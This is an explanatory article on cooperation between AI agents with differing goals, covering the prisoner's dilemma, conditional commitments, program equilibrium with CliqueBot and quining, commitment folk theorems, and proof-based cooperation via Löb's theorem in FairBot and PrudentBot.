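# Cooperation between AI agents with different goals: program equilibrium and mutual modelling in games

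## The prisoner's dilemma and what agents can know about each other

Game theorists and AI researchers study cooperation between AI agents that act for different people or organisations. They ask when each agent, pursuing its own goals, has good reason to choose an outcome that is better for all. Game theorists have asked the same question about people since about 1950. There are new answers for software, because one program can sometimes read, copy or run another before dealing with it.

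Agents of this kind already bargain with each other. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace among 69 of its employees, each represented by an agent running on one of its Claude models. Each agent had $100 to spend and instructions drawn from a short interview with the employee. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without any human intervening or approving a deal. One seller's agent asked $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. In a parallel run, a weaker Claude model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

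Economists call the person an agent acts for its principal. The two agents that settled on $65 ran on the same model but had different goals because their principals had different interests. A higher price helped one principal and hurt the other, although both preferred a sale to no sale. A deal can fall through even when the two sides have similar ideas of fairness. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, Xie (2026) models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that follow equal rules for sharing the surplus but estimate the good's value from different information. Xie finds that these rules can leave no price that both agents accept.

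Project Deal avoided the problem of trusting a stranger to deliver, because the employees were colleagues and met afterwards to hand over the goods. Two agents working for strangers might each have to send something without knowing whether the other will do the same.

### Different goals and shared goals

Agents can fail to cooperate even when they have the same goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this "miscoordination" and uses "conflict" for failures that occur because the agents' goals differ. It illustrates miscoordination with two language models that had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. One had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because both models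 had the same goal, a single message would have solved the problem. Once one driver announces a side, the other has every reason to follow, and the first has no reason to lie.

Messages become less reliable when interests diverge, because each side may gain by misleading the other. Most real dealings involve both shared and opposed interests, and they still do when each agent is loyal to its own principal. Training every agent to be generous is not enough either. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, point out that an agent with access to someone's bank account should not give the money away, and that an agent negotiating a contract should not split the difference when it could get a better deal. Cooperation between such agents has to benefit each principal individually.

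Outside observers can easily confuse an agent that helps its copies because they share its goals with one that cares about the group for its own sake. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, suggest telling them apart by what happens when the agents' interests diverge. The first should stop helping, while the second should continue. It is harder to explain why an agent with neither motive would cooperate.

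### The payoff table

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two people who each own a cap but would rather have the other's. Each decides alone whether to hand theirs over. Suppose two agents face the same choice on behalf of their principals, and each item is worth 1 to the principal who has it and 2 to the other. Cooperating means sending the item, and defecting means keeping it. Each principal ends up with 2 if both agents send and 1 if both keep. If only one agent sends, its principal gets 0 and the other principal gets 1 + 2 = 3.

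| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row's payoff comes first in each cell. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied a game of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The payoffs represent everything the player cares about, so an agent that also valued the other principal's welfare would have different payoffs and be playing a different game.

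A *strategy* is a player's complete plan for choosing its moves. In a single round with simultaneous moves, it is either one of the two moves or a lottery between them. Players who face uncertainty compare *expected payoffs*, meaning the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Let q be the probability that Column cooperates. Row's expected payoffs are then:

- from cooperating, 2q + 0(1 − q) = 2q;
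- from defecting, 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q.

Defecting is better by 1 whatever the value of q. A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the other does. Defection is Row's best response whatever Column does. It also *strictly dominates* cooperation, meaning that it does better against every move the other player might make. Row can therefore choose without predicting Column's move or knowing Column's payoffs. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for Column.

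A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, since a player who switches alone lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. The outcomes in which only one player cooperates are not equilibria either, because that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting.

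Mutual defection is also a poor outcome. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because it raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 2. Although each player reasons soundly about its own move, both end up with half of what they would get if they both cooperated.

The *minimax payoff* is the most a player can secure when all the others act to hold its payoff down. Row's best reply earns 1 + 2q, where q is the probability that Column cooperates, so Column can hold Row to 1 by never cooperating. Any stable arrangement must give each player at least 1, because a player can always get that much by defecting. Mutual cooperation meets this condition, but an arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other always defects gives the cooperator less than 1.

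More talk or better information does not help here, because both players already know the whole payoff table and each would defect whatever the other promised. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on this game and three other social dilemmas, instructing them to maximise their own points. In single rounds, the newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, almost always defected. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

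### Why repetition helps, and when it is missing

The classical remedy is to repeat the game. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability p, and that both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good. Cooperating throughout earns an expected total of 2/(1 − p). Defecting now earns 3 at once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation is at least as good whenever p is one half or more. At the value of 0.8 that Tewolde and colleagues used, it earns 10 against 7. Milder punishments can work too, such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Results called folk theorems extend the point to a wide range of payoffs above the minimax floor. But cooperation of this kind depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If they know, they have no reason to cooperate in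 it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first. They have no reason to cooperate in a single meeting either, since its only round is the last. Software agents may often meet only once, if an operator starts one for a single errand and shuts it down afterwards. Perrault and Wilder add that reputation will have little influence on an agent that does not care what happens to its future continuations.

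### A commitment that is conditional and visible

When players cannot punish defection later, something else must make cooperation the better choice for Column. A commitment by Row can do this, but most commitments do not. If Row commits to cooperating no matter what, Column defects and gets 3. If Row commits to defecting, Column also defects, and the outcome is the same as without a commitment. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), the dilemma disappears if one player can commit to cooperate if and only if the other does. If Row makes this commitment, Column gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so self-interest favours cooperation.

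Column also has to know about the commitment. Suppose Column assigns probability r to Row having bound itself in this way, and expects Row to defect otherwise. Cooperating then earns Column 2r on average, while defecting earns 1 in either case, so Column should cooperate only if r is above one half. If Column has good reason to put r below one half, both players still defect, even when Row's commitment is sincere.

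Taking turns does not remove the need for a binding commitment. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days and who could each help the other with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens first would gladly promise to return the favour, but once the other has helped him, he does better by staying at home, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. The other farmer foresees this and does not help, so both lose their harvests. People get around this problem by signing contracts or letting a trusted mediator decide, but both need a third party or outside power to enforce the arrangement.

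### What is different about software

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) observes that game theorists have mostly had in mind human players, or firms and states run by humans. Game theory's definitions fit software equally well, but its usual assumptions about what one player can learn about another do not.

Anyone who holds an agent's files can copy it, so an agent may have to bargain with a duplicate that serves someone else. This raises the question of whether it should treat its own choice as evidence about the duplicate's, an idea known as superrationality. An agent's code determines its behaviour, so a counterpart with access to the code can study it, or run a copy to see what it does. The operator can also erase the copy's memory afterwards. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that if the test resembles the agent's normal surroundings, the agent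 may be unable to tell whether it is in a simulation or the real encounter.

Players can also commit themselves through code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner study games in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then plays on the player's behalf. A program that cooperates only with certain opponents is a conditional commitment that the other side can inspect. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

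These powers depend on how much access an agent has to the other's workings. The agents in Project Deal exchanged messages but could not see each other's workings, and the reasoning inside a large neural network is hard to follow even for someone who can read its files. Randomness also limits prediction. If an agent uses a source of randomness that its simulator cannot reproduce, the simulation may not match the agent's later move. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies this case. People can also read each other to some extent. Friends often guess each other's intentions correctly, and governments have to debate many of theirs in public. Software may differ from people only in degree in how well it reads others, but no one can run a person in advance to see what they will do.

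### The regress of mutual modelling

Agents that can inspect one another face a problem that ordinary players of the dilemma do not. A player who follows dominance can ignore the other's reasoning, because defection is best whatever the other does. But suppose Row and Column each cooperate exactly when they predict that the other will. To predict Column's move, Row must work out what Column predicts about Row, which depends on what Row predicts about Column, and so on without end.

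If the players stop after a fixed number of steps, their moves can still depend on the guess they start from. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites a result that people can follow at least seven levels of belief about belief, and a computer might manage far more. But extra levels make no difference when both players copy the move they predict, because the starting guess passes unchanged through every level. Both defect if that guess is defection and cooperate if it is cooperation. Other rules have no solution. For example, if Row intends to match Column and Column intends to do the opposite of Row, no pair of moves satisfies them both.

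In programs the regress is literal. Row's program runs Column's program to see what it will do, Column's program runs Row's for the same purpose, and neither ever produces a move. The philosopher Peter Danielson, who designed programs to play the dilemma, had to approximate the conditional strategies he favoured so that his programs could make a move against copies of themselves.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) models conditional commitments in a way that avoids the circle, and shows that they can support any achievable payoffs of a two-player game that give each player at least its minimax payoff. Nigel Howard had earlier avoided the circle by arranging the strategies in levels. Column may choose to cooperate, to defect, to imitate Row or to do the reverse of Row. Row, one level up, may make its move depend on which of those four Column picks. If Column imitates,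 and Row cooperates with an imitator and defects against the other three, both players get 2 and neither can gain by changing. This works because Howard fixed in advance who responds to whom, but two programs that can each read the other have no such order.

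## Program equilibrium: submitting a program instead of a move

Two programs that run each other may never finish, but a program can also read another without running it. John von Neumann pointed out in 1945 that a computer program serves both as a list of instructions for the machine and as a file that any program can read and compare with other files. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used the second role to turn a promise to cooperate with cooperators into a well-defined strategy for a game played only once.

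### The program game

A *program game* can be built on any ordinary game, called the *base game*. Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. A computer gives each program the text of all the programs and runs it. Each program outputs a strategy for the base game, either a single move or a lottery between moves, and the players receive the base game's payoffs. In Tennenholtz's example, the base game is a prisoner's dilemma in which two programmers each choose whether to open their disk space for public use.

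For two players, let U₁(p, q) be player 1's expected payoff when player 1 submits program p and player 2 submits program q, and let U₂(p, q) be player 2's. The pair (p, q) is a *program equilibrium* if

- U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) for every program p′ that player 1 could submit instead, and
- U₂(p, q) ≥ U₂(p, q′) for every program q′ that player 2 could submit instead.

A program equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the program game, and the definition extends to any number of players. When Row switches to another program, Column's program stays the same, but unlike in the base game, Column's move may change, because Column's program reads the text of Row's new program.

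The payoffs in this definition exist only if the programs produce moves. Tennenholtz ensures this by allowing only loop-free programs, which run from top to bottom and stop. A player who submits a faulty program gets a payoff worse than any in the base game. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, restrict the players to a set of programs that all halt when they receive one another as input. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, leave the payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt, and count a program as a possible deviation only if it halts against the others. Without such a rule, a player might gain by submitting a program that makes the other player's program run forever.

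### History

The idea predates the term "program equilibrium". In the 1980s the game theorist Ken Binmore suggested studying players who have their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a text, so each player could read the other's entire method of reasoning. According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), Binmore still rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

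J. V. Howard of the London School of Economics (not the Nigel Howard who arranged strategies in levels) reached a different conclusion in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988). He imagined a tournament with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in which each program receives its opponent's code and has limited time to answer. His program MIRROR cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Suppose five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. Each defector scores 9, from nine rounds of mutual defection. Each MIRROR scores 13, with 2 points from each of the other four copies and 1 point from each of the five defectors.

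Just before the paper went to print, Howard learned that Preston McAfee had established the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Ariel Rubinstein discussed games between programs in a 1998 book. Tennenholtz then named the concept, defined it formally and proved a general theorem about it. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it.

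### CliqueBot

Barasz and colleagues call the program that McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all found CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to it:

```
1  read the opponent's program
2  if the opponent's program is identical to this program:
3      cooperate
4  otherwise:
5      defect
```

CliqueBot loads the opponent's code as text (line 1) and compares it with its own, character by character (line 2). It does not run the opponent's code or predict its move, so it avoids an endless regress of programs simulating each other. If the texts match, CliqueBot cooperates (line 3), and so does the opponent, because its identical program finds the same match. Otherwise CliqueBot defects (line 5), even if the opponent would have cooperated.

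Suppose both players submit CliqueBot, so that each gets 2. If Row switches to any other program, its text differs from CliqueBot's, so Column's CliqueBot defects. If Row's new program cooperates with probability x, Row earns 0 · x + 1 · (1 − x) = 1 − x, which is at most 1 and so less than the 2 Row gets with CliqueBot. The same reasoning applies to Column, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

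Howard points out that the two programs need to share only the routine they use for the dilemma. They could differ in everything else, and could even keep different records of earlier games. This is his reply to the objection that two identical programs are really one player, with no dilemma between them. When two CliqueBots cooperate, each player still wants only its own payoff, unlike close relatives, who might cooperate because they share an interest. If each player cared about the sum of both payoffs, neither would be tempted to defect, because mutual cooperation would be worth 4 to each and a lone defection only 3.

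### How a program can contain its own text

CliqueBot needs its own code to run line 2. Tennenholtz's programming language makes this code easy to get, because the computer supplies the text of every program and the keyword MYPROGRAM stands for the program in which it appears. Getting it is harder for a program that receives only its opponent's code. Such a program cannot simply store a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on.

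The solution is to store half of the program and use it twice. Howard does this with an algorithm written in ordinary English. Its first part, A, is a set of instructions, and its second part is A again in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. Only A followed by "A" passes both checks. The algorithm has exactly this form, so it recognises its own text without storing all of it.

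Howard also wrote a 37-line version in BASIC. The first 18 lines are instructions, the next 18 store the same instructions as data, and the last marks the end. The program goes through its stored data twice, comparing it first with the opponent's instructions and then with the opponent's data. Programmers call this use of a stored copy *quining*. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, guarantees that any program can make use of its own code.

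### The folk theorem

Programs can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz's folk theorem states that a program equilibrium can produce a set of average payoffs exactly when it meets two conditions:

- The payoffs are *feasible*: the players can achieve them with some choice of strategies, each randomising independently.
- The payoffs are *individually rational*: each player gets at least its minimax payoff.

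The proof that such payoffs are achievable constructs one program, which every player submits. The program contains strategies that produce the payoffs, called the agreement, and, for each player, strategies the others can use to hold that player to its minimax payoff. It looks up which player it is playing for and compares the text of every other program with its own. If they all match, it plays its owner's part in the agreement. If one differs, it plays its owner's part in punishing the player who submitted that program.

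If every player submits this program, they all carry out the agreement. If only one player submits a different program, all the others punish that player, who then gets at most its minimax payoff. The agreement gives at least that much, so the player gains nothing by deviating. If several players deviate, the program punishes the first of them in the numbering, but equilibrium only requires that no single player can gain by deviating alone.

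In a two-player game, no equilibrium gives either player less than their minimax payoff, because each player can submit a program that ignores its input and picks a move at random, with probabilities that maximize the player's worst-case expected payoff. The other program can read these probabilities but can't predict which move will be picked, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the player is guaranteed at least their minimax payoff in expectation.

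The theorem also covers lopsided agreements. Suppose player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates with probability 0.6. Their average payoffs are:

- player 1: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4;
- player 2: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2.

Both players submit this program:

```
if the other program differs from this one:  defect
otherwise, if playing for player 1:          cooperate with probability 0.6
otherwise:                                   cooperate
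```

Player 1 would like to defect every time and earn 3. But a program that did so would have a different text, so player 2's program would defect and player 1 would get 1. Player 2 gets nothing 40 percent of the time but averages 1.2, while any other program would provoke defection and earn at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so this is an equilibrium. Unlike CliqueBot, this program is exploitable by design. It compares texts, so when playing for player 2, it cooperates even if player 1's lottery comes up as defection.

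If player 1 cooperates with probability x, the payoffs are 3 − x for player 1 and 2x for player 2. Player 2 accepts as long as 2x is at least 1. The most unequal agreement of this kind therefore has x = 0.5, which gives player 1 an average of 2.5 and player 2 an average of 1, which is what it would get from mutual defection.

### Commitment devices and shared lotteries

Tennenholtz's players randomise independently. In this prisoner's dilemma, that restriction doesn't reduce the average payoffs they can achieve. Cooperating always lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so average payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates. In other games, the restriction can reduce payoffs substantially. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets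 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. If they toss a coin to decide who fights, each averages 5. If each instead fights independently with probability p, each averages 2p² + 10p(1 − p), which peaks at 3⅛ when p = ⅝. For a close variant of this game, Kalai and colleagues report the same comparison, 3⅛ under Tennenholtz's theorem against 5 under their own.

The players create the coin toss themselves. Each submits a contract and a number, 1 or 2. If the numbers match, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes, and if the numbers differ, the players swap roles. Either player can make the toss fair by picking 1 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the other picks, so neither can bias it and they need no referee. If the contracts differ, both players fight, which limits a deviator's payoff to 2. For other odds, the players submit numbers between 0 and 1, and the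 contract uses the fractional part of their sum.

The commitments in this theory can be any *devices* that choose a player's move, such as programs, lawyers, contracts or newspaper advertisements. A device may respond to the other player's device, but not to the move that device chooses. Without this restriction, two shops could each advertise that they will undercut the other's selling price by $50, and no pair of prices would fit both promises. If each advertisement instead states a posted price and a rule for responding to the other's posted price, the two advertisements together determine both selling prices.

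Kalai and colleagues also let every player decline to commit and instead choose a move privately. Their folk theorem still holds. For each finite two-player game, a single set of commitment devices supports all the payoffs the theorem covers, including those that require a shared lottery. They chose this set to make the theorem work and leave open which devices would be natural in real life.

### Contracts that refer to one another

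*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) lets players write any contract that a formal language can express, instead of limiting them to a chosen set of devices. The language can express the contracts they need for cooperation. A 2009 version of the paper uses tax law to illustrate the problem of circular definitions. Pennsylvania exempts residents of another state from its tax if that state has a "reciprocal" agreement, which is defined as one that exempts residents of states with reciprocal agreements.

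Gödel numbers let a contract refer to itself without circularity. Suppose a contract has a blank in it: "Cooperate if the other contract is the one you get by taking text number ___ and writing that same number in its blank. Otherwise defect." This text, with its blank, has a Gödel number, g. Writing g in the blank gives the finished contract, which cooperates if the other contract is the one you get by taking text number g and writing g in its blank. That is the finished contract itself, so it cooperates with exact copies of itself without quoting its own text in full. The same method works for any number of players, and it can produce contracts that refer to each other, so that two states can promise different things.

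When everyone knows everyone's payoffs, the result is again a folk theorem. Peters and Szentes also show that no equilibrium in their game gives a player less than its minimax payoff, a point that, in their view, Tennenholtz had left open. This holds because a player can always sign a contract that leaves all its moves open and then choose the best one.

Contracts achieve less when players have private information, generally supporting fewer outcomes than a central planner could by designing the rules for everyone. The contract a player offers may reveal what that player knows, and a player who intends to deviate can write a contract that exploits that information.

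### When computing takes time

In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) allows any program, including ones that never halt, but multiplies each player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps their program takes and δ is slightly below 1. A program that never outputs a move earns zero, so stalling gains nothing when the base game has no negative payoffs. Fortnow suggests thinking of δ as about 1 − 10⁻¹². At that rate, two CliqueBots would each have to spend almost 700 billion steps comparing their texts before their payoffs of 2 shrank to the 1 that a quick defector gets.

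Fortnow proves a folk theorem for this setting too. When δ is close enough to 1, programs can get arbitrarily close to the payoffs the players want, including payoffs that depend on a shared lottery. If the opponent's program is not the expected one, the punishing program runs it to find its move and then picks the most damaging reply. This punishment can be harsher than Tennenholtz's. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, choosing at random guarantees a player a win half the time. Fortnow's programs cannot randomise, so a deviator whose program the punisher has run loses every time. If the deviator's program tries to run the punisher's program as well, the simulation never ends and the deviator earns zero.

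This also produces an equilibrium in a game that otherwise has none. Two players each name a whole number. Whoever names the higher number wins $100, and they split the money if the numbers are equal. Whatever number one player names, the other can win by naming a higher one, so the ordinary game has no Nash equilibrium. In Fortnow's version, each program names 1 if it recognises the other. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and names a number one higher than the result. The players split the money, less a tiny cost for computing time.

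Some agreements fail, though, when taking longer reduces a player's payoff. In the lopsided agreement above, player 2 averages exactly 1. Player 2 could get the same 1 by defecting immediately, without comparing programs, so even the smallest time penalty makes the agreement unstable. Fortnow's theorem therefore covers only games in which both players can do better than their guaranteed minimum.

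### Different texts and competing agreements

All the equilibria built on exact comparison depend on the players submitting exactly the right text. Suppose Row and Column both write CliqueBot, but Column's version has an extra space. The space makes no difference that matters to either player, but each program finds a mismatch and defects, so both players get 1. In a tournament of ten like Howard's, ten identical CliqueBots would score 18 each. Two groups of five with different texts would score 13 each, and ten programs with ten different texts would score 9 each, the same as if they always defected. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

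A player could give a program a list of other texts to accept, but it is dangerous for only one player to make this change. If Row extends CliqueBot to cooperate with Column's version as well, Row's text changes, so Column's unmodified program still finds a mismatch and defects. Row gets 0 and Column gets 3. Both players must update their programs together and know in advance which programs they want to accept. Howard suggested comparing only the routines that the programs use for the dilemma. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* generalises Howard's program to one that also recognises similar programs.

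An even better program would accept every program that behaves like CliqueBot, however it is written. Peters and Szentes can write contracts that do this because their language can express the condition that two contracts describe the same function. But they note that no machine can apply this test in general, and Fortnow points out that their contracts include functions no ordinary computer can calculate. Practical alternatives must check for less than full equivalence, for instance by looking for a proof that the opponent will cooperate or by simulating the opponent.

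Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If Column's program always defects, no program can get Row more than 1. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any Nash equilibrium of the base game in which players choose definite moves is also an equilibrium of the program game, where each player submits a program that makes the same move regardless of the opponent.

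There is still some reason to prefer CliqueBot to a program that always defects. Suppose Row believes that Column will submit an identical CliqueBot with probability s and will otherwise defect. CliqueBot then earns 2s + 1 · (1 − s) = 1 + s, while always defecting earns 1. But Row still has to choose among countless CliqueBots. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorcing couple who each choose between a tough lawyer and a flexible one. Flexible lawyers cooperate only with each other, and hiring one is never worse than any other option, including having no lawyer. The example works because there is only one kind of flexible lawyer. If there were two kinds that refused to cooperate with each other, each client would have to guess which kind the other had hired.

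Talking beforehand can solve this problem, even though it doesn't help players who choose moves in the ordinary dilemma. Once Row expects Column to submit a particular CliqueBot, Row's best response is to submit the same one, so neither has a reason to break their word. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a buyer and seller who choose from many contracts in an estate agent's office, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Independent developers who have had no contact before their programs meet can't make such an agreement.

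Even players who can talk may disagree about which agreement to choose. The theorem allows both the equal split of 2 each and the unequal split of 2.4 and 1.2. If player 1 submits the program for the unequal split and player 2 submits the program for the equal one, the texts differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1.

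## Cooperation by proving what the other program does

CliqueBot compares texts and ignores what the opponent would actually do. Barasz and colleagues studied programs that look for a mathematical proof about the opponent's move instead. The simplest is FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it:

```
1  read the opponent's program
2  if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with this program:
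3      cooperate
4  otherwise:
5      defect
```

FairBot does not run its opponent, so two FairBots do not simulate each other endlessly. But each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does, and it is not obvious that such a proof exists.

Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show that programs can cooperate this way. In *AI cooperation in practice*, which he wrote in 2010 as Cousin it, he proved that two programs will cooperate if each searches for a proof that both will make the same move, and cooperates if it finds one. Barasz and colleagues also credit him with the proof for FairBot. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that FairBot's rule and the rule in Slepnev's 2010 post are logically equivalent.

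### Proofs about programs

A formal proof is a finite list of statements. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a machine can check them one by one. *Peano arithmetic* (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, covering zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and induction (if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it).

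A program can be encoded as a number, called its Gödel number, and the steps of running it become calculations on numbers. PA can therefore express "Program X cooperates when it reads program Y" as a statement of arithmetic, and may be able to prove it.

Proofs have Gödel numbers too, so PA can also describe its own proofs. For any statement φ, the statement □φ means that some number encodes a PA proof of φ. It reads as "φ is provable". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, stresses the difference between □φ, which is a sentence PA can use inside a proof, and "PA proves φ", which is a claim we make about PA from outside. Three rules connect them:

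1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ, because PA can check the proof.
2. PA proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ, because joining the two proofs gives a proof of ψ. (The arrow means "if … then".)
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first rule stated inside PA.

Mathematicians generally believe that PA is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements. But PA cannot prove this about itself, so it cannot prove □φ → φ for every φ. If φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

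### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb showed in 1955 exactly when PA can prove that a proof of φ would make φ true:

**If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.**

PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only if it can also prove φ. Suppose PA proved □φ → φ but not φ. Adding "φ is false" to PA as an axiom would then give a consistent system, since otherwise PA would prove φ. The enlarged system would prove that PA does not prove φ, because it contains both □φ → φ and "φ is false". But "PA does not prove φ" is equivalent to "the enlarged system is consistent", so the enlarged system would prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for a consistent system that includes PA.

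This argument shows that a proof of φ exists but does not construct one. The direct construction uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as a quining program does. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then φ", and suppose PA proves □φ → φ.

1. If L is provable, then □L → φ is provable, because that is what L says. □L is also provable, by the third rule. Together they give a proof of φ. PA can follow this reasoning, so PA proves □L → □φ.
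2. PA also proves □φ → φ, so it proves □L → φ.
3. But □L → φ is just L, so PA has proved L.
4. By the first rule, PA therefore proves □L.
5. From □L and □L → φ, PA proves φ.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Suppose two programmers write FairBot separately, in different languages. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and let B be the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁. Barasz and colleagues prove both statements as follows:

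1. PA proves □A → B. If a proof of A exists, FairBot₂ finds it and cooperates, and PA can establish this from FairBot₂'s code.
2. PA proves □B → A, from FairBot₁'s code.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. So PA proves that if "A and B" is provable, then □A and □B.
4. Combining these, PA proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

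Each program can therefore be proved to cooperate, so each search finds a proof that the other program cooperates, and both players get 2. Barasz and colleagues call this pattern a Löbian circle. It depends only on what each program does when it finds a proof, so spacing, comments and programming language make no difference. The two FairBots can even use different proof systems, as long as the systems share enough arithmetic for the argument to work. They would still cooperate if one used PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent and the other used PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

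FairBot is also unexploitable. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates, and if PA is sound, the opponent does cooperate. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium. Row could get more than 2 by switching programs only if the new program defected while Column's FairBot cooperated, which never happens.

FairBot as written is not quite a program, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement is provable (Oesterheld, 2022, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*). A working version has to stop searching for a proof at some maximum length, and two such versions still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

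### Why they do not defect

The circular argument does not work for mutual defection, even though mutual defection looks just as consistent. If both FairBots defect, there is no proof that either cooperates, so each has followed its rule. But the argument would need PA to prove that if "both defect" is provable, then both defect. Suppose there is a proof that FairBot₁ defects. FairBot₂ then defects only if there is no proof that FairBot₁ cooperates. Reasoning outside PA, we can conclude that there is no such proof, because we believe PA is consistent and so cannot prove both that FairBot₁ defects and that it cooperates. PA cannot prove this because it cannot prove its own consistency.

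The outcome therefore depends on which move a proof triggers. If a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect, two copies of it defect against each other when the limit on proof length is high enough, even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues confirmed this with a computer-checked proof. The argument is the same as the one for FairBot, with the two moves swapped. It doesn't depend on the payoffs, so the reason FairBots cooperate is not that cooperation is better for both.

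Many readers find it hard to relate the use of Löb's theorem to any reasoning a player might do. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* presents an alternative based on a suggestion by James Payor. In this alternative, a player *betrays* an opponent if it defects even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. A fair player cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will not betray it.

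A fair player never betrays anyone. If there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, there is also a proof that the opponent does not betray it, so the fair player cooperates. Two fair players can each prove that the other will not betray it, so both cooperate. This argument does not need Löb's theorem, but the proof that the new definition is equivalent to FairBot's does.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, because it is easy to prove what CooperateBot will do. It gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the 3 without losing FairBot's cooperation with other programs:

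```
1  read the opponent's program
2  if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with this program
3     and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot:
4      cooperate
5  otherwise:
6      defect
```

DefectBot always defects, and PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the check in line 3 because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

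FairBot passes, but only because line 3 uses the stronger system. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would cooperate. So proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot also proves that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove this, but PA+1 can in a few lines.

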